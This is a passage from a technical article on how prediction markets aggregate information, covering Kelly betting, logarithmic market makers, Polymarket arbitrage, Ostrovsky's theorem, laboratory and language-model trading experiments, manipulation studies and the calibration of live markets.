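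π ln(π/p) + (1 − π) ln((1 − π)/(1 − p)).

If the true probability is 0.7, the relative entropy from it to beliefs of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 is 0.028, 0.082 and 0.583 respectively. The first trader's value is the smallest, so her wealth grows relative to the others', and in the long run she holds almost all of it. The price converges to 0.8, which is ten percentage points too high. The regret bound still holds, because it compares the market only with its own participants.

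Economists call this process market selection. According to *Far from the Madding Crowd* (Bottazzi and Giachini, 2016), Kets and colleagues proved in 2014 that among Kelly bettors with fixed beliefs, only the most accurate survive. Bottazzi and Giachini also note the similarity to Blume and Easley's 1992 results on asset markets. "Most accurate" means having the lowest relative entropy, which is not always the same as being closest to the true probability. If the true probability is 0.2, a belief of 0.32 beats a belief of 0.1, though it is further away.

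More cautious betting can keep several traders in the market. For example, suppose the trader who believes 0.2 is left out, and the traders who believe 0.5 and 0.8 each stake a third of the Kelly amount. When the trader who believes 0.8 has nearly all the money, the price is about 0.8. The other trader then bets as if her belief were 0.5/3 + 2 × 0.8/3 = 0.7, which is exactly right, so she wins money back. When she has nearly all the money, the price is near 0.5 and her opponent bets as if he believed 0.6. He recovers in turn because 0.6 is closer to 0.7 than her 0.5 is.

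Bottazzi and Giachini proved that whenever two fractional Kelly bettors both survive, the price never settles but keeps returning arbitrarily close to each trader's belief. Both can survive only if one overestimates the event's probability and the other underestimates it. If both err in the same direction, the one nearer the truth ends up with all the money, whatever fractions they bet.

Researchers disagree about whether a price that never settles is still right on average. Kets and colleagues concluded from simulations that it is, provided traders bet small fractions of their wealth. Bottazzi and Giachini repeated the exercise with beliefs of 0.3 and 0.8 and a fraction of 0.01, running it a million times for each of several true probabilities. They found a small but statistically significant bias for many of them. They attribute the disagreement to the earlier paper's confidence intervals,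 which they consider too wide because successive prices are strongly correlated.

They agree that the bias disappears as the fraction approaches zero. But a fraction of 0.01 corresponds to a relative risk aversion between 75 and 120. Wolfers and Zitzewitz's best fit for the football contest was about 5, or a fraction of roughly a fifth. At more realistic fractions of a quarter or a half, the bias is much larger. In one of Bottazzi and Giachini's examples, the true probability is 0.2, the traders believe 0.1 and 0.32, and both stake 96% of the Kelly amount. The average price is 0.319, which is further from 0.2 than the first trader's belief. Measured by relative entropy, however, the average price is always closer to the true probability than either belief when both traders survive.

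Traders who learn from the price can make it less accurate. A trader too small to affect the market can apparently do well by adopting the last price as her belief, since her wealth grew in all of Bottazzi and Giachini's numerical examples. But if she is one of only two traders, each new price lies between her belief and her opponent's. She adopts that price, so the next one is closer to her opponent's belief. The price ends up at the opponent's belief even if she knew the true probability at the start.

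The selection argument also assumes that the market is closed and that people bet according to their beliefs. If losers can top up their accounts from their wages, wealth no longer tracks forecasting records. Beygelzimer and colleagues add that a Kelly bettor will outlast other kinds of bettor whose log loss is equal or worse, but may also take money from better forecasters who size their bets badly. The market's forecasts can then be much worse than those of its best forecaster.

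### The logarithmic market maker

A market of Kelly bettors cannot start unless at least two people disagree and have money to stake. The logarithmic market maker can trade with a single person. An earlier section described it as a way for people to take turns revising a forecast, and *A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning* (Chen and Vaughan, 2010) also presents it as a shop that sells contracts at changing prices.

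Let q_i be the number of contracts on outcome i that traders hold. The market maker keeps track of a cost function,

C(q) = b ln(Σ e^(q_i/b)),

and anyone who changes the holdings from q to q′ pays C(q′) − C(q). The price of a very small purchase is the slope of the cost function,

p_i = e^(q_i/b) / Σ e^(q_j/b).

These prices are always positive and add up to 1. Buying contracts on one outcome raises its price and lowers the others.

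In a market on a yes-or-no event with b = 100 and a starting price of 0.5, a trader who wants to move the price to 0.8 must raise the odds from 1 to 4, so she buys 100 × ln 4 = 138.6 contracts. She pays 100 × (ln 5 − ln 2) = 91.6, or about 0.66 per contract, because the price rises as she buys. If the event happens, her profit is 47.0. If it doesn't, she loses the 91.6. This profit and loss are exactly 100 times the changes in the logarithmic score when a forecast moves from 0.5 to 0.8. If she believes the event's probability is 0.8, her expected profit is 19.3, and it would be lower if she stopped at any other price.

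The same formulas limit what the market maker can lose. If outcome i happens, the market maker pays out q_i and has collected C(q) − b ln n, where n is the number of outcomes and b ln n is the cost function's starting value. Since q_i − C(q) = b ln p_i, the loss is b ln n + b ln p_i, where p_i is the final price of the outcome that happened. The second term is never positive, so the loss is at most b ln n. With b = 100 and two outcomes, the maximum is 69.3. If trading stops at 0.8 and the event happens, the loss is 69.3 − 22.3 = 47.0, which is the trader's profit. The loss approaches the maximum only when traders push the price of the correct outcome close to 1, and the market maker makes money if that price ends below its starting value.

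The sponsor has to choose b in advance, and the formulas don't determine the right value. With b = 200, traders would have to buy 277 contracts to move the price from 0.5 to 0.8, and the sponsor could lose at most 138.6. A smaller b reduces the maximum loss but lets one modest purchase move the price a lot.

A trader cannot gain by splitting a purchase into several steps, because the total payment depends only on where she starts and finishes. In *An Axiomatic Study of Scoring Rule Markets*, Frongillo and Waggoner (2017) proved that any mechanism that has this property and rewards honest reports must pay traders the change in their score under some scoring rule. They also proved that, for events with finitely many outcomes, only close relatives of cost-function markets always let traders sell a contract back for more than its worst possible payoff. For instance, a market for a median can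 score forecasts by their distance from the result, but its traders may be unable to exit their positions.

### Trades as training data

Computer scientists use a similar formula to learn which of several experts to trust. In each of T rounds, every one of N experts has a loss between 0 and 1. An algorithm puts weights on the experts, and its loss is the weighted average of theirs.

Follow the Leader, the obvious method, puts all the weight on the expert with the smallest total loss so far, and it can fail badly. Suppose two experts begin with losses of 0.5 and 0. The second expert loses 1 in the next round, the first loses 1 in the round after that, and they keep alternating. The leader is then always the expert about to lose, so the algorithm loses 1 in every round after the first, while each expert loses in only about half of them.

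Follow the Regularized Leader avoids these jumps by choosing weights w to minimise Σ w_i L_i + R(w)/η, where L_i is expert i's total loss so far, R is a convex function called the regulariser, and η sets how quickly the algorithm reacts. A suitable R penalises putting nearly all the weight on one expert, so small changes in the losses change the weights only slightly.

Chen and Vaughan showed that a market maker with a convex cost function solves the same problem. Its prices are the probabilities p that maximise Σ p_i q_i − α(p), where α is a convex penalty function. The market maker becomes a learning algorithm if we treat each loss of ℓ as a sale of εℓ contracts, where ε is a small number. Total holdings are then q_i = −εL_i, so maximising the market maker's expression is the same as minimising Σ p_i L_i + α(p)/ε. The parts correspond as follows.

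| Market maker | Learning algorithm |
|---|---|
| Outcome i | Expert i |
| Sale of εℓ contracts on outcome i | Loss of ℓ for expert i |
| Price of outcome i | Weight on expert i |
| Penalty function α | Regulariser R |
| Trade size ε | Learning rate η |

For the logarithmic market maker, α(p) is b Σ p_i ln p_i. It is lowest when all outcomes have the same price and highest when one outcome is certain. The difference between these two values is b ln n, the market maker's maximum loss. The corresponding algorithm is Weighted Majority, which multiplies each expert's weight by e^(−ηℓ) after a loss of ℓ and rescales the weights so they add up to 1. The quadratic scoring rule corresponds to another standard algorithm, online gradient descent.

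If the market maker can lose at most B, and φ limits how sharply its prices respond to trades, then the algorithm's regret is at most B/ε + εφT/2. The weights react too strongly when ε is large and too slowly when it is small, and the best choice of ε gives a bound of √(2BφT). For the logarithmic market maker, B = b ln N and φ = 2/b, so b cancels and the bound becomes 2√(T ln N). With ten experts, the bound is about 303 after 10,000 rounds and 3,035 after a million, so the bound on regret per round falls from about 0.03 to 0.003.

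The argument also works in reverse, and *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* (Chen, Fortnow and colleagues, 2008) had already used the regret bound for Weighted Majority to derive the market maker's maximum loss of b ln n.

The equivalence seems to explain less about why such markets forecast well than Chen and Vaughan suggest. The experts here are the possible outcomes, and their "losses" are the trades people make, whereas in the Kelly theorem the experts are traders, whose losses depend on what actually happened. If every trader shares the same mistaken belief, the market maker's prices will come to reflect it, with very low regret.

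### Why consistent prices are hard to compute

At a racetrack, a bet on a horse to win does not change the odds that it will finish in the top two, although logically it should. A single market maker covering every possible order of finish would keep the two sets of odds consistent. Covering combinations need not require a larger subsidy. Hanson noted that a market maker for n yes-or-no events and all their combinations has 2^n outcomes and can lose at most b ln(2^n) = n × b ln 2, the same as for n separate markets.

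The sum in the price formula can have too many terms to add one by one. If each of the fifty US states can go either way, there are about 10^15 combinations, and pricing "the Democrat wins Ohio" means adding the terms for half of them. Algebra sometimes avoids this, but Chen and colleagues proved that there is probably no general shortcut, even when traders may only bet that a horse will finish in a given position, that one horse will beat another, or that at least one of two events will happen.

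Their proof for the last kind of bet uses the market maker's prices to count how many outcomes of N events meet a list of k requirements, such as "A or B" and "not A or C". Each of the 2^N outcomes starts with a weight of 1. Buying b ln(2^N) contracts on a requirement multiplies the weight of every outcome that meets it by 2^N. After someone has bought this amount on every requirement, each outcome that meets the whole list has weight 2^(kN), and any other has at most 2^((k−1)N). The other outcomes are too few for their combined weight to reach 2^(kN). The total weight can be calculated from the prices, and dividing it by 2^(kN) and rounding down therefore gives the number of outcomes that meet the whole list.

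Counting such outcomes is #P-hard, meaning that a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem of counting easily checked solutions. Nobody knows a fast method, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The theorem concerns exact prices in the worst case, so prices in particular markets may still be fast to compute. Chen and colleagues cite an efficient method for bets on how far teams advance in a knockout tournament. *Designing Automated Market Makers for Combinatorial Securities* (2024) shows that for bets on whether a number falls in a given interval, existing algorithms take time proportional to the logarithm of the number of possible values, and that no algorithm can do better.

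*Efficiency of Constant Log Utility Market Makers* (2025) extends the hardness result to a class of market makers that set prices by holding a utility function constant, so changing the market maker doesn't necessarily help. Without a market maker, one can efficiently match traders' bets on finishing positions with each other, but there are so many possible bets that a trader may find no match.

Chen and colleagues instead propose approximate prices for horse races. Their algorithm stores one price for each horse in each position, so a race with n horses needs n² prices instead of n! prices. After a trade, it adjusts the affected prices, then repeatedly rescales the rows and columns until each adds up to about 1. The market maker's loss remains bounded. Logical induction relaxes consistency differently, requiring only that no efficiently computable trader can exploit the prices.

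### Arbitrage on a large exchange

On Polymarket, a large exchange that runs on a blockchain, people mostly trade with one another through lists of buy and sell orders. Each outcome of an election has its own market, with a YES contract on that outcome and a NO contract against it. The exchange doesn't force the YES prices of rival candidates to add up to 1, so consistency depends on arbitrageurs, traders who look for combinations of contracts that yield a sure profit.

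*Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues, 2025) estimated that arbitrageurs made about $40 million in markets that closed between April 2024 and April 2025. In 7,051 of 17,218 yes-or-no questions, the YES and NO prices added up to well under 1 at least once. A language model also checked 46,360 pairs of markets about the 2024 US election for outcomes that logically depended on each other, and marked 1,576 pairs as dependent. After an automatic check and a manual one, only 13 pairs met the paper's strict definition, which excluded looser links such as the one between winning a swing state and winning the presidency.

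Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes (2026), in *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets*, estimated only $291,424 for the same twelve months, less than 1% of the earlier estimate. Most of the difference comes from how the two papers define arbitrage. Saguillo and colleagues grouped each account's trades over 950 blockchain blocks, roughly half an hour, and allowed the account to skip unlikely outcomes, so they probably counted some ordinary bets as arbitrage. Gebele and colleagues required either a complete set of contracts bought within ten minutes or a conversion that used contracts acquired about ten seconds earlier, so they must have missed some slower arbitrage.

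Gebele and colleagues also excluded trades between YES and NO on the same question, because Polymarket shows YES and NO orders as two views of one list. In a week of data from May 2026, the two views matched exactly except for 20 isolated glitches. Saguillo and colleagues had compared average prices of completed trades and carried old prices forward for up to two and a half hours, so some of their 7,051 cases may have come from comparing a new price with a stale one.

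Gebele and colleagues estimated a total profit of $1.12 million across all events listed through the end of 2025, excluding a suspicious seven-minute burst of trades that would have added $382,000. About 97% of the $1.12 million came from traders who used Polymarket's conversion tool. In a race between A, B and C, a NO contract on A plus a NO contract on B pays 1 if A or B wins and 2 if C wins. This is the same as 1 in cash plus a YES contract on C. The tool lets traders immediately exchange the two NO contracts for the cash and the YES contract, but not the other way around.

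The gaps were much more common in the direction the tool does not cover. In a sample of hours from April and May 2026, Gebele and colleagues found 2,098 episodes in which YES contracts were too cheap relative to NO contracts, and only 36 of the opposite kind. Of the 624 episodes whose duration they studied, 366 lasted at least 50 minutes. The median duration was 16 seconds for the cheap-YES episodes whose beginning and end they could observe. On an older version of the exchange, which had no conversion tool, the two kinds were about equally common. But that version also differed in many other ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the tool's effect.

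Without the tool, an arbitrageur has to buy every YES contract and wait for the event to settle. If the whole set costs 0.98 and settlement is a year away, the riskless profit is about 2%, which may be less than the money would earn in a bank. So the prices can stay inconsistent even though everybody sees the gap. Gebele and colleagues built a prototype of the missing conversion. If Polymarket adopted it, one could check whether gaps in YES prices became as rare as those in NO prices.

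## When prices reveal what traders jointly know

The traders in the last two sections mostly kept their own beliefs whatever the price did. This section assumes instead that each trader knows the others have evidence she lacks, and treats their trades as clues to it. In the earlier example, two directors each reached 0.7 on independent evidence. If the first announces 0.7, the second can work out how strong her colleague's evidence must be and announce 0.84. The first can then work out how strong the second's evidence is and move to 0.84 too, although neither has described her evidence to the other.

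### Agreement by announcement

The theory behind this example assumes a finite list of possible states of the world. Everyone has the same prior, meaning the same probabilities for those states before seeing any private evidence. Each person's evidence then rules out some states. A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two people with a common prior cannot have common knowledge that they give an event different probabilities. Let E be the smallest set of states that they commonly know to contain the true one. The first person's possible evidence divides E into pieces. If it is common knowledge that her probability is 0.7, it must be 0.7 in every piece, so the event's prior probability given E is also 0.7. The second person has the same prior and the same E, so by the same argument her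 probability must also be 0.7.

John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis showed in 1982 how people can reach this point. People take turns honestly announcing their probabilities, and each announcement rules out the states in which the speaker would have announced something else. There are finitely many states, so eventually the announcements stop ruling any out. From then on everyone's probability is common knowledge, and by Aumann's theorem these probabilities are all equal. People may still not have pooled all their evidence, as an example below shows.

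### Why anyone trades

Agreement is a problem for a market because people who agree have no reason to bet. Suppose one director offers to sell a contract at 0.6 and the other thinks it is worth 0.7. The buyer should ask what the seller knows. If both still want to trade after considering this, each must expect to profit from the other, but people with a common prior cannot have common knowledge that they both expect to profit.

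Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey turned this into the no-trade theorem in 1982. If people have already made every trade that benefits them all, new private information will not lead them to trade again. Galanis (2025), in *No Trade Under Verifiable Information*, notes that their result assumes risk-averse traders who agree on how to interpret the evidence.

The theorem's assumptions can fail in real markets in several ways. A sponsor may subsidize trading through a market maker. Informed traders can also profit from noise traders, who trade for reasons unrelated to the contract's value, such as a need for cash or loyalty to a candidate. Or traders may start from different priors and continue to disagree after hearing each other out.

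Different priors do not always make trade possible. If everyone knows that one trader always knows what the contract will pay, the others should refuse any deal she offers, whatever their priors. This is a problem even if insiders' profits are acceptable, because a market without trades cannot reveal what the insider knows. Galanis suggests that investors are willing to buy catastrophe bonds, which lose their whole value if a specified disaster happens, because everybody knows that no scientist can be certain in advance that a large hurricane will come.

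### Ostrovsky's theorem

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis assumed that people announce their probabilities honestly, but a trader who can trade again later may do better by hiding what she knows. Ostrovsky (2012), in *Information Aggregation in Dynamic Markets with Strategic Traders*, proved that for many contracts such hiding does not change where the price ends up.

He studied a fixed number of risk-neutral traders who have a common prior and whose combined information determines the contract's value. In one version of his model, they take turns moving the price of a market maker such as the logarithmic one. In the other, they trade alongside noise traders, and competing market makers, who see only the total demand, set the price equal to the contract's expected value. In both, there are infinitely many trading opportunities, at ever shorter intervals, before a fixed closing time.

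The theorem depends on whether the contract is separable. A contract is not separable if there are a probability distribution over the states and a price v such that:

- the contract's value differs from v in at least one state with positive probability, and
- every trader's expectation of the value is exactly v, whatever her private information.

At such a price, nobody expects to profit from a trade even though the price may be wrong. If no such distribution and price exist, the contract is separable. Ostrovsky proved that the price of a separable contract converges to its expected value given everyone's pooled information, in every equilibrium and for every common prior. He also proved that for any contract that isn't separable, the price fails to converge to that value in some equilibrium for some prior.

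The simplest failure involves two traders who each privately see one fair bit, a 0 or a 1, and a contract that pays 1 if the bits differ. Whichever bit a trader sees, the other is equally likely to match or differ, so each trader gives the contract a 0.5 probability of paying. If the price starts at 0.5, neither expects to gain by moving it. The price stays there and neither trader learns the other's bit, although together they know the answer. Even if they took turns honestly announcing their probabilities, they would both say 0.5 forever.

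Now let the contract pay only if both bits are 1, and let the price start at 0.25. A first trader who sees a 0 sells until the price is 0, and one who sees a 1 buys until it is 0.5. The second trader then knows both bits and moves the price to the right value.

This contract is separable, because no prior can leave it at an uninformative price. If some trader might have seen a 0, her expectation in that case is 0, so v must be 0. A trader who sees a 1 would expect more than 0 if both bits might be 1, so the probability that both are 1 must be zero, and the price of 0 is correct. If no trader might have seen a 0, both bits are certainly 1, so v is 1, which is also correct.

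Ostrovsky gives an equivalent test, building on work by DeMarzo and Skiadas. A contract is separable if, for every price v, we can assign each trader a number for each thing she might see, so that the numbers for what the traders actually see add up to a positive total whenever the contract is worth more than v and a negative total whenever it is worth less. For the contract on two 1s and any price between 0 and 1, we can assign +1 to seeing a 1 and −2 to seeing a 0. The total is 2 if both bits are 1, −1 if only one is, and −4 if neither is.

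No such numbers exist for the contract on differing bits at a price of 0.5. The totals for (0, 1) and (1, 0) would both have to be positive, and the totals for (0, 0) and (1, 1) both negative. But each pair of totals adds up to the sum of all four numbers, which cannot be both positive and negative. A trader who sees a 1 knows the contract pays if the other bit is 0 and doesn't pay if it is 1, so she cannot tell whether her own bit should raise or lower the price. The same is true of a trader who sees a 0.

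Many useful contracts are separable. If each trader knows the profit of one division of a firm, a contract that pays if the firm's total profit exceeds a target is separable, because its payoff never falls when a division's profit rises. A contract that pays in exactly one state is also separable. Ostrovsky expects traders to pool their information in a market with a contract for every state, so a sponsor worried about the two-bit example could offer a contract on each of the four combinations.

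The failure also looks less serious if the prior is not perfectly balanced. Suppose the second bit is 1 with probability 0.51. The first trader now values the contract at 0.51 if she sees a 0 and at 0.49 if she sees a 1. If she moves the price to her valuation, the second trader learns her bit. Ostrovsky notes that with almost any prior, traders in the market-maker version will pool their information in every equilibrium where they don't randomise. He leaves the other cases open. But a real market would have to convey the bit through a one-point move in price, which a single careless trade could erase.

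The proof uses a hypothetical outsider who knows the traders' strategies and watches the price. Her beliefs must eventually settle, because a Bayesian cannot expect to keep changing her mind by large amounts forever. Suppose they settle while two different values of the contract are still possible. By separability, some trader could then expect a profit of at least some fixed size from correcting the price, however late it is. A trader who passes up that profit is not playing her best strategy, which contradicts the assumption of equilibrium.

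This argument does not show how quickly the price becomes accurate, and it relies on traders understanding one another's strategies perfectly. Ostrovsky proved that an equilibrium exists in a version of his models where traders choose from a limited set of order sizes, but he did not prove that one always exists in the original models.

### When traders delay or bluff

The speed depends largely on whether a trader earns more by revealing her information early or late. Suppose each of the two directors has evidence that is right 70% of the time, and the first can trade both before and after the second. Under the logarithmic rule with b = 1, the first director expects to gain 0.082 by moving the price from 0.5 to her own belief at once. If she waits until the second director has traded, she expects to gain only 0.069, because his trade has already revealed part of what she knew.

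Under the contract on two 1s, the same calculation shows that the first trader does better by waiting. She expects to gain 0.216 if she trades honestly at once. If she leaves the price at 0.25 whatever she has seen, and the second trader then honestly reveals his bit, she expects to gain 0.347. His bit makes hers more valuable because she needs both to know that the contract pays.

Two signals are substitutes if each improves the forecast less when the other is already known, and complements if each improves it more. The directors' evidence consists of substitutes. The bits in the "differ" contract are extreme complements, because either is useless without the other. *Informational Substitutes* (2017), by Yiling Chen and Bo Waggoner, proves that if signals are substitutes in a suitably strong sense, traders reveal what they know at their first opportunity in every equilibrium.

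With complements, a trader may even want to bluff. Suppose the first trader sees a 0 and so knows that the contract on two 1s is worthless, but she buys until the price rises from 0.25 to 0.5, as if she had seen a 1. This costs her 0.405. Half the time, the second trader has a 1, believes her, and pushes the price to, say, 0.99. The first trader then sells until the price is 0.01 and gains 4.60. Her expected profit is 1.89, compared with 0.288 from selling honestly at the start. Honest trading therefore cannot be an equilibrium here, and a sensible second trader would anticipate the bluff and trust her less.

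Ostrovsky describes two earlier results that fit this pattern. In 2007, Chen and others found that honest trading by everyone at every turn is an equilibrium under the logarithmic rule if signals are independent given the outcome, as the directors' are. In 2008, Dimitrov and Sami found that honest trading is generally not an equilibrium if signals are independent without conditioning on the outcome, like the two bits, and that no equilibrium then guarantees that all uncertainty disappears after a finite number of turns. They proposed paying less for later trades. If the payments shrink fast enough, a trader gains almost nothing by waiting and will be nearly honest.

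By Ostrovsky's theorem, the price of a separable contract still converges to the value implied by the traders' combined information. But a forecast taken from the price partway through trading may reflect a bluff, or may miss information that traders are deliberately holding back.

### Traders who dislike unknown odds

The theorem also assumes that each trader can put a single probability on every event. Many people can't, and they dislike bets whose odds they don't know. Economists call this dislike ambiguity aversion. One way to model such a trader is to give her a range of probabilities and assume she judges each trade by the least favourable one.

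Suppose one piece of evidence would give a trader a probability range of 0.4 to 0.7, and another would give her a range of 0.3 to 0.6. At a price of 0.5 she doesn't trade in either case, because any trade would lose money on average under some probability in her range. The other traders therefore learn nothing about which evidence she has.

Galanis and two colleagues showed in 2024, in theory and in an experiment, that ambiguity aversion can stop traders from pooling their information even when the contract is separable (reported in Galanis 2026, *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*). The starting price then matters, because it may already lie in a range where nobody wants to trade. They also identified a smaller class of "strongly separable" contracts that avoid the problem. Ambiguity aversion seems a more practical worry than the perfectly balanced bits, because people are most likely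 to be unsure of the odds of unusual events, which are often the ones a sponsor would want a market on.

### Experiments with people

In a laboratory, the experimenter hands out the private information and so knows what the price should be. Charles Plott and Shyam Sunder ran one of the first such tests of pooling in 1988. Their traders pooled their information when they could trade a separate contract for every state, but not in some other designs. This result agrees with Ostrovsky's view of markets with a full set of contracts. *Reconsidering Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information* lists eight later studies that found substantial mispricing in single-asset versions of Plott and Sunder's experiment.

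In *How Much Information Is Incorporated into Financial Asset Prices?*, Page and Siemroth (2021) used 664 experimental markets from five studies to estimate how much of traders' information ended up in the price. Prices reflected almost all of the public information but less than half of the private information.

This result is a serious challenge to anyone who justifies prediction markets by their supposed ability to collect private knowledge. It is consistent with Ostrovsky's theorem, which assumes perfectly rational traders with unlimited chances to trade, but it suggests that ordinary people in sessions of ordinary length don't get near the limit the theorem describes. However, the estimate is an average over many designs, and laboratory traders are often students with little money at stake. Professional traders with more to gain might do better.

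### Experiments with language models

Galanis ran a similar test in January 2026 with language models as the traders. In each market, three models traded in a fixed order through a logarithmic market maker, for three, six or nine turns in total. The three yes-or-no signals, such as whether sales in a given country would exceed a million, were each equally likely to be yes or no. Together the traders always had enough information to determine the contract's value. All the contracts were separable, so in theory the price should have become accurate in every case.

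He ran 1,772 markets, using eight models in twelve teams and four designs of increasing difficulty. In April he added 576 markets with three newer models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro). The table shows the median final probability on the correct outcome in the January markets, and how often the final price came within 0.1 of the contract's true value. The January teams in the fourth column are the four that scored highest on a general index of model ability.

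| Contract pays if | Each trader sees | Median, all January teams | Accurate, top January teams | Accurate, April teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least two signals are yes (all three are) | Own signal | Almost 1 | 66.0% | 80.6% |
| All three are yes (two are) | Own signal | Almost 1 | 86.8% | 100% |
| All three are yes (they are) | Own signal | 0.73 | 43.8% | 51.4% |
| Exactly two are yes (all three are) | The other two signals | 0.5 | 22.2% | 16.7% |

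The hardest design is a version of an old puzzle about people who can see each other's hats but not their own. Every trader sees two yeses and has to work out whether her own signal is also a yes. The first trader can only report 0.5. The others can infer that she did not see two noes, because she would then have known that the contract was worthless.

The second trader also says 0.5, and the third can now work out the answer. If the third signal were a no, the second trader would have seen a yes and a no. She would have known from the first trader's price that the remaining signal was a yes and pushed the price to 1. She didn't, so the third signal must be a yes. All three are therefore yeses, and the contract pays nothing.

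Few markets reached this point. In the hardest design, 30.3% of the January markets ended within 0.1 of the wrong answer and 37.6% ended near 0.5. With the April models, only 10.4% ended within 0.1 of the wrong answer, but 66.0% ended near 0.5. A price of 0.5 is less harmful than one close to the wrong answer, but it is no more useful to someone who wants to know the answer.

Galanis compares these results with experiments on people, who rarely manage more than two steps of reasoning about what others know. But the third trader may reason well and still leave the final price at 0.5. The second trader's silence is informative only if the second trader would have spotted the answer in the other case. If the third trader doubts that, 0.5 may be her best forecast. The experiment measures how well a team reasons together, so a capable trader may do poorly because she has good reason to distrust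 her colleagues. Each design also used the same true signals every time, so the results may partly reflect how well the traders' habits happened to suit those signals.

Longer trading generally did not help, and neither did letting the models post public comments. Galanis ran 1,728 more markets in which he told the models what had mattered in the first ones, but the prices were no more accurate. He also asked another model to judge whether the public comments revealed the trader's private signal. The comments were most revealing in rounds 3, 6 and 9, the three possible last rounds, even when the market was going to continue. Yet the first and second traders did not become more open on their own last turns, when honesty could no longer hurt them. These models concealed information without planning when to reveal it, unlike the strategic traders in Ostrovsky's proof.

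### Can someone push the price?

A manipulator wants the price to be wrong, perhaps to make a candidate look popular. Robin Hanson and Ryan Oprea have argued that manipulators may improve a market. If the available evidence supports 0.6 and a manipulator buys until the price is 0.7, anyone who knows that evidence can sell and expect to gain 0.1 per contract. The manipulator is in effect a noise trader who pays informed people to take part. Traders who expect manipulation have more reason to gather information, so the price may become more accurate than it would be without manipulation. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) cite this effect in *Crowds Believe in You* but add that it requires informed traders who are willing to trade.

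The argument also requires those traders to recognise that the price is wrong. When they see the price jump to 0.7, they don't know whether the buyer is a manipulator or has good evidence. Traders who never learned from prices would reverse the whole jump, but they would also ignore genuine information. A false price can last longer when traders learn more readily from prices.

Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, ran an experiment on 817 markets on Manifold, a site where people bet with a play currency that they could at the time convert into charitable donations. They randomly raised each market's price by five percentage points, lowered it by five, or left it alone. The average gap between the raised and lowered prices was about ten points at first, 7.5 after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days, which is still over half the original gap.

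Prices recovered more fully in markets with more traders and more activity. They also recovered more fully when the same question appeared on the forecasting site Metaculus, which gave traders another forecast to compare with the price. This supports the idea that the distortions lasted because people had treated the false prices as evidence. A follow-up with a currency that users could exchange for dollars gave broadly similar results.

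Earlier tests had found much less. In 1998, Colin Camerer reported placing bets on randomly chosen racehorses and cancelling them about 12 minutes later. The bets' effect on the odds seems to have vanished within about 20 minutes. However, racegoers have a lot of experience with similar races and probably agreed more closely on what the odds should be.

The Manifold result is strong evidence against the claim that markets always correct themselves quickly, but it hardly tests Hanson and Oprea's argument. The average market had 27 traders when the experiment began, and Rasooly and Rozzi left out markets that would have cost more than 200 units of the currency ($2) to move. A trader who corrected one of these prices would have earned a few cents for a charity. If someone spent millions to distort a market, traders could earn much more by correcting it.

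Large traders can nevertheless move large markets for a while. In 2024, a French trader's $45 million in bets on Donald Trump temporarily raised Trump's price on Polymarket, although a large bet may reflect a sincere belief rather than an attempt to manipulate the price. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026) simulated an election market with a rich, biased trader. The distortion was proportional to that trader's share of the money and the size of his error, and it lasted longer when other traders followed the price or learned slowly. But the other traders regularly received signals about true public opinion, so they were likely to correct the price eventually.

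The two sides mostly disagree about how many informed traders are waiting for an opportunity. Galanis describes a 2024 study by Bossaerts and others of markets with a logarithmic market maker. The study found that only a small minority of participants traded as if they were informed. Only this minority earned the profits that informed traders should earn, and the markets they traded in gave better forecasts. In a market that no informed trader is watching, even a small manipulation may last. Someone who hopes to change a decision that depends on the price has an additional reason to manipulate it.

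### How accurate live markets are

Outside the laboratory, nobody knows what the traders' pooled information would imply, so researchers usually test calibration instead, by checking whether events priced at 0.4 happen about 40% of the time. This test is much weaker. The market on whether two bits differ is perfectly calibrated at 0.5, because the bits differ half the time, but its price reflects none of what the traders know.

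Live markets have forecast fairly well on average. Berg and others later compared the Iowa markets with 964 polls across the five US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004, and again found the markets more accurate, this time in 74% of comparisons. Galanis cites a 2026 study by Diercks, Katz and Wright in which markets on Kalshi, a regulated US exchange, forecast inflation and economic growth about as well as professional forecasters, or better.

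An average can hide errors in particular kinds of market. *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026) cites a finding by Akey and others that biases were especially large in Polymarket's weather markets. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) compares calibration by subject on Kalshi and Polymarket, and finds that larger trades in Kalshi's political markets were associated with more compressed prices, meaning prices too close to 0.5. People who make large trades might be expected to be better informed, and the paper treats the pattern as still needing an explanation.

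Prices also tend to be less accurate when the event is far in the future. As with slow arbitrage, traders could earn a return elsewhere while they wait, which deters those betting against an unlikely event more than those betting on it. At a price of 0.20, someone who believes 0.22 puts up 0.20 and expects a return of 10%. Someone who believes 0.18 must put up 0.80 to bet against the event, and expects 2.5%. If both could earn 4% elsewhere, only the buyer trades, and the price ends up too high. At high prices the effect is reversed, so waiting pushes prices towards 0.5. This adds to the favourite-longshot bias that Ottaviani and Sørensen explained by limited budgets.

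Page and Clemen found this pattern in 1,787 markets on the former exchange Intrade, with biases of 4.7 to 10.9 percentage points, according to Maresca's *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026). Distant events are also harder to forecast, so the effect of waiting is hard to isolate. Maresca therefore simulated markets with language models as traders, gave them the same information each time, and changed only the wait, from four days to two years. The longer wait added a bias of only 0.72 points. Paying interest on open positions, as Kalshi and Polymarket now do, restored about 83% of the lost accuracy and raised the share of wealth that traders put into the market from 17% to 62%.

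This does not yet show that waiting hardly matters. An instruction saying that it must wait two years may affect a language model less than the same wait would affect a person who could spend the money. Kalshi began paying interest only in October 2024 and Polymarket in September 2025, so there are still few long markets on which to check the result.

In another 2026 study, Chen, Zhu and Zheng examined 6,150 Manifold markets in which one person held most of the relevant information, because people had asked about their own futures, such as whether they would finish a thesis draft by Friday. The answer was yes 4.4 percentage points less often than the final prices implied. For comparable markets on outside events, the difference was 0.9 points.

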